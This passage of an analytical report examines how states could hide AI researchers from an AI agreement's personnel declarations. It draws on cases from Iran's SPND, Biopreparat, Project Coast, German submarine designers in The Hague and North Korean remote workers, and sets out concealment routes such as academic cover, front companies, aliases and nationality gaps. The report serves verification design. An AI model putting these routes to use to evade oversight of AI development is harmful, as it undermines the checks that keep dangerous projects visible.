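| Internal security forces | No | National and regional totals, leaving out lightly armed civil police |
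| Troops under United Nations command | No | Total |
| Troops crossing the area for up to seven days | No | Nothing |

Most naval personnel fell outside the ceiling too, as did civilians employed by the armed forces, since the agreement covered only military personnel.

The states put no ceiling on internal security troops, but each country had to tell the others how many it had and in which regions. An AI agreement could likewise require states to report how many military researchers they have without naming them. That would be a much narrower exemption than letting a state say nothing about them.

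The negotiators also anticipated that states would move people into exempt bodies. If a state transferred an army unit to its internal security forces, it had to notify the others by the day of the transfer, giving the unit's location and strength before and after the transfer and the heavy weapons it held. The troops still counted towards the ceiling until the following year's annual exchange of information. The state then had to give 42 days' notice before it stopped counting them, and provide supporting information to any other state that asked.

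A new force outside the ceiling could also come under it if its structure and weapons made it capable of ground combat abroad. Any state could raise the question in a joint body, which would judge the force by what it could do, whatever its government called it. This test would be harder to apply to AI researchers. Inspectors can see the armoured vehicles and artillery that a battalion needs to fight abroad, but a person who can train a frontier model looks much like any other programmer.

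The 90-day rule shows how a time threshold can leave a gap. Four reservists who each served 90 days could fill one post for 360 days, and none of them would count towards the ceiling. The agreement partly closed this gap by requiring states to report the total number of reservists called up, and to give notice if more than 35,000 were on full-time duty at once. A secret AI project could stay far below any such number. If it needed 50 people at a time, it could rotate 200 through the year in 90-day terms.

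Checks on the figures were modest. States reported authorised strength, meaning the number of posts, which under the agreement "will approximate" the number of people serving. Inspectors visiting a site received a briefing on how many people served there and an explanation of any difference from the declared figure. They could ask whether a building was a barracks or a mess hall. The agreement was politically but not legally binding, and receiving another state's figures did not imply accepting them as true. These checks were arguably enough for armies, where a few hundred uncounted soldiers would make little difference, but an error of that size in an AI declaration could hide an entire project.

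### Officers who keep their company jobs

In June 2025 the US Army created Detachment 201, a reserve unit for senior technology executives. It announced the first four members in *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025): Shyam Sankar of Palantir, a data analysis company; Andrew Bosworth of Meta; Kevin Weil of OpenAI; and Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer and by then an adviser at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. They became lieutenant colonels and serve as part-time advisers while continuing their civilian careers.

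Three more executives joined the Executive Innovation Corps in June 2026, including Serkan Piantino, who co-founded Facebook's AI research group. According to the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026), the first group had advised on data about munitions supply chains, investment in the army's factories, autonomous systems and defence against drones. The army had also shortened the time to directly commission skilled civilians from more than 18 months to about six.

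The army commissioned these executives openly, publishing their names and photographing the ceremony. Most of the public criticism has concerned conflicts of interest, because some of the executives' companies sell to the military. DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026) reports that the officers must disclose their finances confidentially and stay out of any matter that affects their own financial interests, that lawyers review each task they receive, and that the law bars them from choosing vendors. The army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, said that Sankar could not work on AI programmes in his reserve role but had helped manage talent.

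A list organised by employer would include a reserve officer who worked at an AI company, because the company would declare him. But if the agreement exempted all members of the armed forces, he could be left off the list because of a few weeks' service a year. CFE-1A would have counted him as a soldier only if he served full-time for more than 90 days in a row. Negotiators of an AI agreement could similarly exempt only people whose main job is military.

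The shorter commissioning time also matters because a state that can turn a civilian into an officer in six months can move people between two annual declarations. A verifier who received the list every January might see a researcher listed at a company one year and not find her on the list the next.

### What the military can hide, and what it can't

Military service should make a leak less likely, because an army can vet and watch a small group closely. Baker and colleagues warn that a violator might do this. If it cut each person's yearly chance of exposing the project from one in 2,000 to one in 10,000, the risk for a team of 50 over three years would fall from 7 per cent to about 1.5 per cent. The one in 10,000 figure is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how much military discipline lowers the rate.

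A whistleblower in a military unit would also have fewer ways to report violations. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme in which employees regularly travel to a neutral building where they can report violations safely, perhaps with an offer of asylum for them and their families. But a state could exclude the people who know the most, choose whom to send based on loyalty, or privately threaten employees' relatives. The report therefore assumes that whistleblower programmes can help in open fields, such as academic research in open societies, but not with militaries or secret government projects.

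Inspection has similar limits. A state that refuses to let inspectors onto a base may be hiding an AI project, or it may be protecting something else. Harack and colleagues cite Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations inspectors because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security apparatus to attack his regime. They therefore advise states not to put AI data centres near advanced weapons or other sensitive equipment. A state that ignores this advice may have a sincere objection to inspectors, but the verifier still can't see the chips.

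The transfer is harder to conceal, because colleagues would notice if a well-known researcher left her company and stopped publishing. But the state can say, perhaps truthfully, that she has joined the defence ministry, and the verifier has no right to ask what she does there.

One researcher's move from a company to the military would prove little, because armed forces have plenty of permitted work for AI researchers. Suppose 100 researchers leave companies for the military in a typical year to do permitted work, and ten leave to join a forbidden project. The chance that any one of them has joined the forbidden project is one in eleven. If eight people from the same model-training team left for the military within a few months, the verifier would have much better grounds for suspicion. A state could avoid this pattern by moving people slowly or recruiting newcomers instead.

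The researchers would also need computers. Baker and colleagues define large-scale AI work as using thousands of specialised chips for several months, and most military units have nowhere near that many. The state could buy the chips, which would require suppliers and a lot of electricity, or it could give the unit time in a civilian data centre, where the operators might notice an unfamiliar customer. An intelligence agency that already ran large data centres for other purposes would find this easier. Even an ordinary unit could do some early algorithmic research, which needs little hardware.

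## Could universities and cover companies employ them instead?

When a researcher joins an intelligence agency, outsiders can at least see that she has left her old job. At a university or a company, she could keep a visible job and do much of it honestly. She might teach, publish or write software for customers while hiding the job's real purpose.

A hypothetical statistics professor lectures, supervises doctoral students and spends the rest of her week designing training methods for a covert project. Her contract, office and tax return are all genuine. The state leaves her off the personnel declaration and, if asked, says that she is a statistician. If she spent little enough time on the project, she might even fall below the threshold. A verifier could find her in the staff directory within minutes but would still have to show what her work was for.

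### University posts in Iran after 2003

The case most like Professor K.'s involves nuclear weapons. According to the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015), the agency had information that relevant work began in Iran in the late 1980s. In the early 2000s the work became concentrated in the AMAD Plan, led by Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. Iran reportedly halted the plan in late 2003, recorded the results, and cleaned or disposed of the equipment and workplaces. Fakhrizadeh later founded the Organization of Defensive Innovation and Research (SPND, from its Persian initials) at a site near Malek Ashtar University in Tehran.

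Documents that Israel took from a Tehran archive in 2018 suggest what Iran planned for the staff. *Breaking Up and Reorienting Iran's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Albright, Heinonen and Stricker, 2018) describes eight meetings in August and September 2003 at which officials discussed splitting the warhead project into open and secret parts. Work could go into the open part if officials could explain it as something else. One participant objected that they had no innocent explanation for neutron research, so it had to stay secret. Another said that the total number of people in the two parts "will not decrease".

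One planning document proposed two new university centres, for applied physics and for research on shock and explosions. Neither would have any administrative link to the warhead project, but the project's leader would have a say in who ran them. An outsider comparing organisation charts would have found no connection, because the only connection was the project's leader. Another document, dated 2007 and obtained by *The Times* of London, recommended staffing a neutron project with people who had done similar calculations before. A verifier with a list of the earlier staff could have looked for the same names.

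The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2019), an American think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, describes how this worked for an Iranian explosives project. Iran gave the project's test site a cover story about non-nuclear and civilian tests, moved some of the project's activities to universities and research institutes, and prioritised keeping its workforce.

This evidence has weaknesses. Israel chose which documents to share, and Albright and his co-authors, one of whom used to run the IAEA's inspections, note that some of the material had not yet been fully vetted. They had the minutes of the meetings only in Israel's translation. Stone (2019), in *New U.S. Sanctions Put Spotlight on Iranian Research Institute*, reports that the names of people the United States sanctioned for links to SPND seem to have come from the same archive, so the sanctions may not be independent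 confirmation.

Even the source of the remark about staff numbers is uncertain. Albright and colleagues attribute it to Mohammed-Mehdi Hadavi, a defence ministry official, while a later study from the same institute attributes it to Mohammad Mahdi Tehranchi, a physicist. The minutes probably gave only first names. A verifier matching a declaration against transliterated records would face this problem thousands of times.

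The Institute for Science and International Security's later study, *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*, looks at eleven scientists whom Israel killed in June 2025. All eleven had links to SPND, nine had worked on the AMAD Plan and ten held university posts. The posts involved real academic work. Iranian state television credits Tehranchi, for example, with more than 98 articles and dozens of supervised theses, and he became president of the Islamic Azad University system.

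The eleven may not be typical, because Israel picked the names and people with long public careers are easier to identify. Iranian media named eight others who died in the war, some of them possibly bystanders, but the institute found too little public information to connect them to SPND or AMAD. In *Before winding down the war, US and Israel are determined to wipe*, Salem and Shalev (2026) had the same difficulty with a younger nuclear scientist killed this year. They found a few papers, an inactive social media page and a record of doctoral study between 2010 and 2017.

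Some links were much easier to find. In 2016 an Institute of Applied Physics agreed with a branch of Islamic Azad University to equip laboratories, do joint research and help the institute recruit postgraduates. Iran Redline, which published the agreement, noticed that the institute shared an address and telephone number with SPND. The man who signed for the institute also ran an SPND group, according to the US Treasury.

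### What Iran disputes, and what the posts prove

Iran denied to the IAEA that it had ever had a coordinated weapons programme, and specifically that the AMAD Plan had existed as part of one, but it confirmed a significant proportion of the agency's information about which organisations existed. The agency concluded that a structure suitable for coordinating weapons-related work was in place before the end of 2003. Some activities took place later, including computer modelling of a nuclear explosive between 2005 and 2009, but the agency judged that they were not part of a coordinated effort.

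The IAEA had no credible indications of weapons-related work after 2009. World Nuclear News' *IAEA adopts final assessment on Iranian nuclear program* quotes the agency's director general as saying the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some technical skills. RFE/RL (2015) reported that Abbas Araqchi, then Iran's deputy foreign minister, rejected even the claim about studies and said the findings confirmed the programme was peaceful.

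American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007, with high confidence, that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003. Albright and colleagues argue instead that the programme never fully stopped, and that Iran broke it into smaller pieces which universities could house. Much of this disagreement is about coordination. Ten professors working on ten related problems might be a weapons programme or an ordinary research community, depending on who sets the problems and collects the answers, which a list of their names and employers wouldn't show.

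American officials took a middle position when they announced the sanctions in March 2019. In a briefing that Iran Watch reproduced as *Senior Administration Officials on Iran* (2019), they said SPND had more than a dozen subordinate groups and still employed people from the AMAD Plan. One official called it a way to "keep the gang together". Asked whether SPND was doing illegal weapons work, he said parts of it seemed designed to give people work that had civilian or conventional uses but could easily be redirected. He called those uses the cover, and added that the work might well be useful in its own right.

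If he was right, SPND was keeping a team ready more than it was hiding a project. A state would have to declare such a team only if an AI agreement covered people with the relevant skills, not just those doing forbidden work. The state would then also have to list a great many genuine professors.

The academic cover also produced evidence against Iran. Professors are expected to publish, and the IAEA found that some openly published Iranian papers resembled studies described in its intelligence, with matching passages of text and some of the same dimensions. Iran replied that the papers on neutron calculations came from one person's doctoral work, and showed inspectors the thesis. Scher notes that the IAEA collects scientific literature systematically and suggests doing the same for AI. A researcher under academic cover could avoid this risk by publishing nothing, but that would look odd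 to her department.

Visits to ordinary premises had mixed results. Intelligence documents described three workshops that had supposedly made parts for a redesigned missile warhead. Inspectors visited two of them in October 2015 and found that their features matched the descriptions. The match made the documents more credible but couldn't show what the workshops had been making in 2003.

Iran may since have given up some of this cover. Avaz's *Iran nakon izraelskih atentata preostale nuklearne naučnike premjestio na sigurne lokacije*, citing *The Telegraph*, quotes an Iranian official as saying that most surviving nuclear scientists had moved to safe locations and that universities had replaced those who taught. Israel reportedly has a list of about 100 of the scientists. Students would notice if several lecturers in one department left in the same term.

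### Biopreparat

A state can use a company to hide purchases, a payroll or both. According to the IAEA, Iran bought equipment, mainly for nuclear fuel work, through companies with no direct connection to its atomic energy organisation or its defence ministry. Orrick's *OFAC sanctions persons connected to an Iran defense entity* (2019) mentions three "front and cover companies" among the SPND-linked bodies that the United States sanctioned. The State Department later sanctioned another, called Ideal Vacuum, for trying to buy equipment abroad that could be useful in nuclear weapons research. Those firms attracted attention through what they tried to buy. Biopreparat shows how far a state can go to hide what employees do.

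The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and set up Biopreparat soon afterwards. Biopreparat was officially a civil organisation, and it did make vaccines and other medical products, but its institutes also developed anthrax, plague and other agents for the armed forces. Ken Alibek, its former first deputy director, put its staff at more than 30,000. Many of them knew only their own part of the work.

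Western governments had little solid information about Biopreparat until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain. Alibek, one of its senior officials, moved to the United States in 1992 and described the organisation. Neither man's employment had been secret, but outsiders had lacked somebody senior enough to explain what the institutes were for.

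In January 1991, between the two defections, British and American specialists visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts had innocent explanations for most of what they saw. But at the institute in Koltsovo, Siberia, technical staff told a visitor that they had worked with smallpox virus, and senior officials then denied it. The visitors already knew from Pasechnik what to ask about. That probably made such a slip more likely, and it certainly made the slip easier to recognise.

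Biopreparat also gives a rough check on the leak rates Grimes calculated. Suppose it had an average of 15,000 employees, half its peak, over the 15 years before Pasechnik left. If the chance of exposure had reached one half by then, as Grimes assumes for his own cases, each person's yearly probability of exposing it was about three in a million, close to his PRISM figure of four in a million. If only one employee in ten knew enough to expose the programme, the rate for each of them rises to about 31 in a million. Even at that rate, a team of 150 would have a 1.4 per cent chance of exposure over three years.

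This is one case from a state that made leaving very hard, and the average staff figure is a guess. Still, it suggests that the low PRISM rate isn't an outlier, which is a problem for a verifier who relies on defectors.

### Project Coast

South Africa's apartheid government used private firms for its chemical and biological weapons programme, Project Coast. Wouter Basson, a military doctor, ran it from the early 1980s. Delta G Scientific handled most of the chemical research and Roodeplaat Research Laboratories most of the biological work. Both looked like commercial laboratories and took on some outside business. Their scientists were company employees, so a list of military staff would not have included them.

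Several investigations exposed the programme, most of which weren't looking for weapons scientists. In 1992 President F. W. de Klerk ordered an inquiry into the armed forces' covert activities, and financial investigators then began tracing the money. In January 1997 police arrested Basson on drug charges and recovered trunks full of project documents. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which examined abuses under apartheid, publicly questioned scientists from the front companies in 1998. A court acquitted Basson of all criminal charges in 2002.

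An AI verifier couldn't count on such a sequence. South Africa had changed its government, and the new one had little reason to protect the old one's secrets. Auditors also had a reason to look, because public money had passed through private companies and some people had profited from it. Payments to a university department would raise fewer questions, because universities routinely receive state money.

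### Disguised chip companies in Taiwan

Taiwan restricts Chinese investment in its technology companies and Chinese recruitment of its engineers. In March 2025 its Investigation Bureau said it was investigating 11 Chinese firms for illegal recruitment. One was SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. The bureau said SMIC had used a company registered in Samoa to open a subsidiary in Taiwan that passed as an ordinary foreign investment, and had recruited local engineers through it. Investigators searched 34 places and questioned 90 people. According to the bureau, other firms had opened offices without approval or used employment agencies that falsely assigned their staff to Taiwanese companies.

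These companies mostly hid who the employer was. The engineers did the work they appeared to be doing, so they could describe it truthfully without exposing anything. To uncover the arrangement, an investigator would have to trace the company's owners and money, or find that the company paying the engineers wasn't the one giving them instructions.

Taiwan's government wanted to find the offices and could search them, read company filings and summon staff. Under an AI agreement, the government with those powers might be the one hiding the researchers. The Taiwanese method would work better against a state that placed its team in another country, whose authorities would have their own reasons to investigate.

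### Aliases at a Chinese lithography project

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on advanced chips. The prototype could generate the necessary light but had not yet produced working chips. The team included former engineers from ASML, the Dutch company that is the only commercial maker of these machines. Reuters' sources said that one of them received an identity card in a false name along with his signing bonus, and that inside the laboratory he recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases.

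The account comes largely from unnamed people familiar with the Shenzhen project, which became public because some of them talked to a reporter. The project was not breaking any arms control agreement. Los Alamos also gave well-known physicists false names, but to protect a laboratory whose existence was secret. In Shenzhen, the false names reportedly hid where specialists from a small and recognisable field were working.

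If a state listed a researcher under an alias, a verifier searching the personnel declaration for the real name would not find it. But the alias would lack the degree, former employers, old classmates and perhaps patent that an experienced engineer normally has, unless somebody faked them. A verifier could ask for two or three facts about each person's career before the current job and check them with whoever made the original record.

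### The records each cover left behind

All five cases left ordinary records or witnesses, though in several no outsider could use them for years. Some entries on pay and insurance are inferences from how such organisations normally work.

| Case | Pay, insurance and money | Registers and publications | Premises | Colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | University salaries; attempted purchases abroad | Papers, theses and a shared telephone number | SPND's site near a university; workshops | Students, co-authors, replacement lecturers |
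| Biopreparat | State salaries and research budgets | Civil institutes with genuine medical products | Large institutes and production plants | Two senior defectors; technical staff |
| Project Coast | Military money paid to private firms | Company accounts and ownership records | Two commercial-looking laboratories | Scientists who later testified |
| Chip firms in Taiwan | Wages and insurance, possibly under another employer's name | A Samoan parent company | Unapproved offices | Engineers questioned by investigators |
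| Lithography project | Large signing bonuses | Earlier careers at ASML | A guarded site in Shenzhen | Former colleagues who recognised one another |

The declaring state could alter many of these records or refuse access to them, because it runs the tax office, the social insurance system and usually the company register. It has less power over a foreign journal, a supplier's order book or a co-author abroad. SPND's telephone number was useful because it appeared on a document written for another purpose.

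### What an AI team would leave

Iran's officials sorted their work by whether they could explain it and whether it would leave detectable traces of nuclear material. By the first test, almost all AI research could be done openly. A better way of training a model has obvious uses in medicine, translation or advertising, so a statistician could easily explain why she is working on one. The second test is harder for an AI team to pass once it needs a lot of computing power.

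How well a university could hide this work depends heavily on how much computing it needs. Eight H100 chips running for 90 days use 17,280 chip-hours. At an illustrative rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour, that costs about $43,000, which a research grant could cover. Running 5,000 chips for 90 days uses 10.8 million chip-hours and costs $27 million. It would also draw roughly seven megawatts of electricity, including servers and cooling, and few university departments could explain either that cost or that power use.

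Grants and university accounts would therefore be much better evidence of large training runs than of early algorithmic research, much of which needs little hardware. Professor K. could do that early work on equipment her department already has, without any unusual spending.

A cover company could afford more, but it would need a line of business that justified the spending. Sixty machine-learning specialists on very high salaries would stand out at a firm that claimed to make accounting software, first in its payroll and then in its insurance and tax records. So would a contract for 5,000 chips. The most believable cover would be a company that already uses chips on that scale for permitted work, such as serving existing models. Few such companies exist, and an agreement would probably require them to declare themselves anyway. Biopreparat's cover worked partly because nobody had to inspect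 vaccine makers.

The state could also place the researchers at a university and run their experiments in a distant data centre under another customer's name. Neither place would look unusual, but somebody would have to open the account, pay for it and move data between the two. Scher suggests using financial intelligence to look for chip rentals and hiring. Each is common on its own, so an investigator would need to connect a rental to a group of people whose stated work didn't require it.

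That connection would be hardest to find if the state owned the data centre and sent no bill. The verifier would then have to rely on evidence from the data centre's operators, its electricity supply and any monitoring attached to its chips. A few colleagues might also notice that a statistics department with no cluster of its own kept producing results that needed one.

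## What if the researchers are foreign contractors or dual nationals?

Professor K. is a citizen of the state that hides her, and she lives, works and is paid there, so that state clearly has to declare her. For many AI researchers, it is less clear which state has to declare them. Some hold two passports or work from home for a company in another country. Others are contractors rather than employees, sometimes hired through an agency in a third country.

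An agreement would need a rule for assigning foreign contractors and dual nationals to a state. The rule could use citizenship, residence, place of work or where the employer is based. Most people would be assigned to the same state under any of these rules, but a state that wants to hide researchers can look for people who wouldn't be.

### One researcher and four states

Suppose a researcher, Dr R., is a citizen of states A and B. She lives in C and works from home, designing training methods for a firm based in D. All four states have promised to declare "their" covered persons, but the agreement doesn't define "their", so each state interprets it in its own way.

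| State | Whom it regards as its own | Why it leaves Dr R. out |
|---|---|---|
| A | People who work in A | She works in C |
| B | People who live in B | She lives in C |
| C | Employees of firms based in C | Her firm is in D |
| D | Citizens of D | She is a citizen of A and B |

None of the four has lied, and each can show that it treats everyone the same way, so the verifier could accuse them only of choosing a convenient interpretation.

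If all the states used the same rule, at least one would have to declare Dr R, but other people would then go undeclared instead. If state D has something to hide, which group it could leave off its list would depend on the rule chosen.

| Shared rule | Who must declare Dr R. | Whom D could still leave off |
|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | A and B | Every foreigner who works for it |
| Residence | C | Everyone who lives abroad, including daily commuters |
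| Workplace | C | Everyone who works for it remotely from abroad |
| Employer's base | D | Self-employed contractors, and staff whom a foreign firm pays |

Another state should declare most of these people, but it may not know enough to do so. Governments often don't know what their citizens abroad do for a living, and A may not even have Dr R.'s address. C probably knows where she lives because she pays tax there, but it has only her word for what the firm in D pays her to do.

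Residency cut-offs also create gaps. Tax law commonly treats a person as resident in a country after 183 days there in a year. Under that test, someone who spends 120 days a year in each of three countries is resident in none of them.

Tax officials have dealt with people like Dr R. for decades. The OECD's model tax treaty applies a series of tests to a person whom two states claim as a resident: where she has a permanent home, where her personal and economic ties are closest, where she usually lives, and which citizenship she holds. The tests are meant to pick one state, so that she isn't taxed twice. In a personnel declaration, a duplicate entry does little harm but a missing one could hide a project, so it would make more sense to require every state with a link to Dr R. to declare her.

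That works only if the states give names, because a verifier can't tell from headcounts that the same woman has been counted four times. If a tenth of 20,000 researchers appeared on two lists each, the total would be 22,000, and the extra 2,000 would be more than enough to hide a missing team.

### The German submarine designers in The Hague

Germany's submarine designers found a gap of this sort in the 1920s. The Treaty of Versailles forbade building or acquiring submarines "in Germany", which the Allies took to include designing them, according to Rössler's *Die deutschen Uboot-Konstruktionsbüros* (1997). Germany also had to stop its citizens from enrolling in foreign armed forces or helping to train them. A German who designed submarines for a private company abroad arguably broke none of these rules. The treaty didn't bind the Netherlands, which had been neutral in the war.

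The navy and the shipyards had closed their submarine design offices by mid-1919. But Krupp, the industrial group that owned the Germaniawerft yard in Kiel, kept its submarine designers, and other specialists went to advise Japan and Argentina. In July 1922 Germaniawerft and two other German yards, AG Weser and Vulcan, founded a joint design firm. They gave it a Dutch name, Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw (IvS, "engineering office for shipbuilding"), and meant to register it in the Netherlands to get around the treaty. Its technical director was Hans Techel, who had designed submarines at Germaniawerft since 1907.

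The Dutch government refused to register a firm under German management, so IvS could move to The Hague only after a Dutch lawyer registered it in his own name. Nine engineers and a secretary arrived in the summer of 1925, and Techel followed in February 1926.

Each yard owned 24 per cent of IvS. The other 28 per cent belonged to Mentor Bilanz, a Berlin cover company that claimed to do bookkeeping and financial consulting but channelled money for the German navy. The navy was therefore the largest shareholder, and it put in a million Reichsmarks from a secret fund to help IvS win its first important order, two submarines for Turkey.

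The designers used foreign customers and yards to test boats that Germany couldn't build. A submarine built in Spain became the forerunner of the German navy's Type IA, and one built in Finland became the model for its Type II. By early 1934 IvS also had a draft of the Type VII, which Germany later built in larger numbers than any other submarine. The navy's front firm in Berlin organised secret training for submariners, mainly in Finland.

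All this took few people. The technical office of the German submarine inspectorate had a staff of 157 in the spring of 1917. IvS employed 40 Germans and some Dutchmen in September 1933, according to an article in the Dutch newspaper *De Tijd* that *Russian engineers studying German submarine designs at The Hague, Netherlands* (2017) summarises.

As that article suggests, the bureau was hardly a secret. The newspaper printed its address and reported that a former German naval officer ran it and that IvS was designing a cruiser for the Dutch navy. The cruiser gave the host government a reason not to ask many questions. The boats also aroused suspicion. According to the Auckland Star's *German U-Boats* (1939), the British naval writer Maurice Prendergast pointed out that the Finnish yard had begun one submarine "to the order of nobody in particular" and that no government had ordered the Spanish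 one. He also recognised Techel's name.

Outsiders had more trouble proving that the German navy was behind the firm. Mentor Bilanz closed in April 1928, after a scandal over the secret funds of the naval captain who had financed it. But nobody had exposed Mentor Bilanz itself, and its staff kept working and had a new front company by autumn. In 1934 the New York Times reported on the close ties between IvS and the navy. The report hurt the firm's business, and in December the navy decided to hand its shares to the shipyards.

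By then IvS had done most of what the navy needed, as Rössler describes, and its engineers were already going home to prepare production. Germany launched its first new submarine in June 1935. *The fight of the Navy against Versailles 1919* (Schuessler, 1937) is a secret official account of the navy's evasions. Its table of contents, reproduced by Harvard's Nuremberg Trials Project, dates the preparations for a new submarine arm from 1920.

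If a personnel agreement had existed at the time, only a citizenship rule would have required Germany to declare the 40 Germans. The other three rules would have required the Netherlands to declare them. Most of the designers used their real names and had worked together before the ban, so an inspector could probably have traced them through old staff lists, as in the Iranian case.

### The American rule on "US persons"

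In October 2022 the United States introduced something close to a citizenship rule. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a "US person" needs a licence to support the development or production of certain advanced chips in China. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, and anyone in the United States. This part of the rule took effect on 12 October, five days after the first changes in the package, according to Gibson Dunn's *US New Export Controls on China for Semiconductor Manufacturing Technology* (2022).

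Companies reacted almost at once. The Dutch company ASML told its employees in the United States to stop serving customers in China while it worked out which factories the rule affected. The order applied to foreigners living there as well as to Americans, TechCentral reported. Three American equipment makers, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, withdrew staff from YMTC, China's leading maker of memory chips, according to BNN Bloomberg (2022). Dozens of employees of American equipment firms had been stationed at YMTC's factory to maintain and upgrade the machines, according to Asia Business Daily's *Due to Biden's Export Controls... US Semiconductor Equipment Companies Begin Halting Support*.

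Chinese employers also moved quickly. TelecomLead's *China’s YMTC asks US employees to leave due to chip export restrictions* relays press reports that YMTC asked Americans in core technical posts to leave, and that the equipment maker Naura told its American employees in China to stop developing components and machinery. The rule changed behaviour even though the United States had no inspectors in these firms. A licence requirement of this kind puts each American at personal risk of prosecution, so the government doesn't depend on the employer's honesty alone.

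People could also change their official roles without leaving. AMEC, a Shanghai maker of chip equipment, had American citizens among its senior staff, including its founder, Gerald Yin. It said its business was "operating as normal", according to South China Morning Post's *China chip tool firm AMEC says its business is ‘operating as normal’*. Shen's *China's top chip equipment maker sees two US executives step aside* reports that two of the Americans, Ni Tuqiang and Yang Wei, later stopped being "core technical personnel" but remained employees. AMEC cited personal reasons for the change. The two may have stopped doing technical work, but an outsider who saw only the new job category couldn't tell.

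Yin changed his citizenship. AMEC described him as an American in its 2022 annual report and as a Chinese national in its 2024 report, according to Yicai Global's *Yin Zhiyao, the founder of China Micro Semiconductor, renounced his American citizenship* (2025). Caixin's *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* (2026) reports that the company announced in January 2026 that he would sell a 0.046 per cent stake in AMEC to pay taxes related to restoring his Chinese nationality. Neither article establishes that he changed citizenship because of the American rule, though the change did remove him from one of the rule's categories.

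Outsiders could follow these changes because AMEC is a listed company and has to tell its shareholders about them. An unlisted laboratory would have no such duty. Some changes would still show up in the US government's quarterly list of people who have given up their citizenship, though the list has omissions. China doesn't recognise dual nationality and requires people who regain Chinese nationality to give up any other. So a verifier could reasonably ask a state for the date of any change of citizenship and keep the person under the old state's duty for some years afterwards.

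American officials found that citizenship alone was too broad a test. In October 2023 they exempted people working for companies headquartered in the United States or certain friendly countries, provided the companies don't have majority owners in China or other restricted countries. An American engineer could then do work for ASML without a licence that she would still need a licence to do for AMEC. The resulting rule combines two of the four tests, citizenship and employer.

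### North Korea's remote workers

If Dr R. never meets her colleagues in person, the firm in D may not know who she is. North Korea has placed its own people in remote jobs at foreign companies, where they earn money for the government under false identities. The employers in these cases are victims, not accomplices in hiding researchers from a verifier, but the cases are the best public evidence of how such workers are discovered.

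In December 2024 American prosecutors unsealed an indictment of 14 North Koreans. They alleged that two companies, one in China and one in Russia, had employed at least 130 North Korean IT workers and earned at least $88 million over about six years. Those totals work out to about $9,400 per worker per month, close to the minimum of $10,000 that managers had told each worker to bring in.

Christina Chapman, who lived in Arizona, helped another group by running a "laptop farm". Companies sent computers to her home, thinking they were for American employees, and workers abroad operated them remotely. The group used 68 stolen identities, got jobs at 309 American businesses and brought in more than $17 million. The FBI searched Chapman's house in October 2023, about three years after the scheme began, and seized more than 90 laptops. In July 2025, a court sentenced her to eight and a half years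 in prison.

The scale was still growing when prosecutors announced more cases in June 2025. The FBI had searched 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states. According to one indictment, a group had used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get work at over 100 companies. One worker abroad had accessed files at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

Ordinary hiring checks did poorly at detecting false identities. KnowBe4, a computer security training company, hired a North Korean in 2024 after four video interviews and a background check. He passed the background check because he used a real American's identity. The company caught him after the laptop it had sent him began loading malware and its security staff contacted him.

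Other clues came from outside the employer. Chapman's group reported wages to the tax and social security authorities under the stolen names, which left real people with tax liabilities for money they had never earned. After one worker makes a mistake, many computers at one address or several salaries going to one account can also expose the group.

Only some of this would help an AI verifier. KnowBe4 wanted to know who its employee was, but a firm that knowingly employs Dr R. for a covert project would have no reason to investigate her. A state can also issue genuine papers in an invented name instead of stealing an identity, so no victim would be alerted by an unexpected tax bill. The clues most likely to survive are held by banks, internet providers and landlords in the country where the researcher lives, but finding them depends on whether that country's government wants to look.

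Even an honest state could unknowingly file an inaccurate declaration in such cases. If the American government had drawn up a personnel declaration from those companies' payrolls, it would have had the right number of people but listed the owners of the stolen identities instead of those who did the work.

### Matching two states' reports

Because Dr R. has links to several states, a verifier can ask two of them about her independently. In a system of paired declarations, D would report that one of its firms employs her in C, and C would report that she lives there and works for a firm in D. The verifier would compare the two reports and ask about any entry that appears in only one.

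Nuclear inspectors already do this with goods. Under the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that the IAEA's board approved in 1997 to give the agency more information and access, a state that exports certain nuclear equipment must file quarterly reports giving the item, quantity, place of intended use and date. The importing state has to confirm the delivery only if the agency asks, and has 60 days to reply. For uranium meant for non-nuclear uses, both the exporter and the importer must report each year any shipments above ten tonnes, and any smaller ones that add up to more than ten tonnes.

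People are harder to match than equipment. A centrifuge part has to cross a border to be of any use, and customs officers may record it. Dr R. can start work for D from home, so there may be no visa or flight to record. The duty to report would therefore have to begin with her contract or her first payment.

A dual national such as Dr R. could register as a resident of C with her passport from A and give the firm in D her passport from B. C and D could then both report her truthfully, and the verifier would see two different people. The agreement could require every entry to include all of a person's citizenships and passport numbers, but C and D may know only what she chose to show them.

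Honest mistakes would also give the verifier many mismatches to investigate. Suppose that 1,000 researchers live in one state and work for a firm in another, and that each state accidentally misses 4 per cent of them. If the mistakes are independent, about 77 people will appear on only one list, and one or two will appear on neither. Now suppose that D deliberately leaves out ten more people, whom C reports with its usual accuracy. Nine or ten of them will probably show up as mismatches, out of about 86 in total, so about one mismatch in nine will be deliberate. The verifier could manage to investigate that many, and each check would be far more likely to find a deliberate omission than a check of someone chosen from the whole profession.

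The method fails when there is no second report. A citizen of D who lives in D and works for a firm there has no link to another state. In practice, the method also fails if the second state has stayed outside the agreement. In 1991 Iran imported about 1.8 tonnes of uranium compounds from China without telling the IAEA. China didn't join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, so it had no duty under the treaty to report the export. Iran acknowledged the import only in 2003, and argued that the amount had been too small to report.

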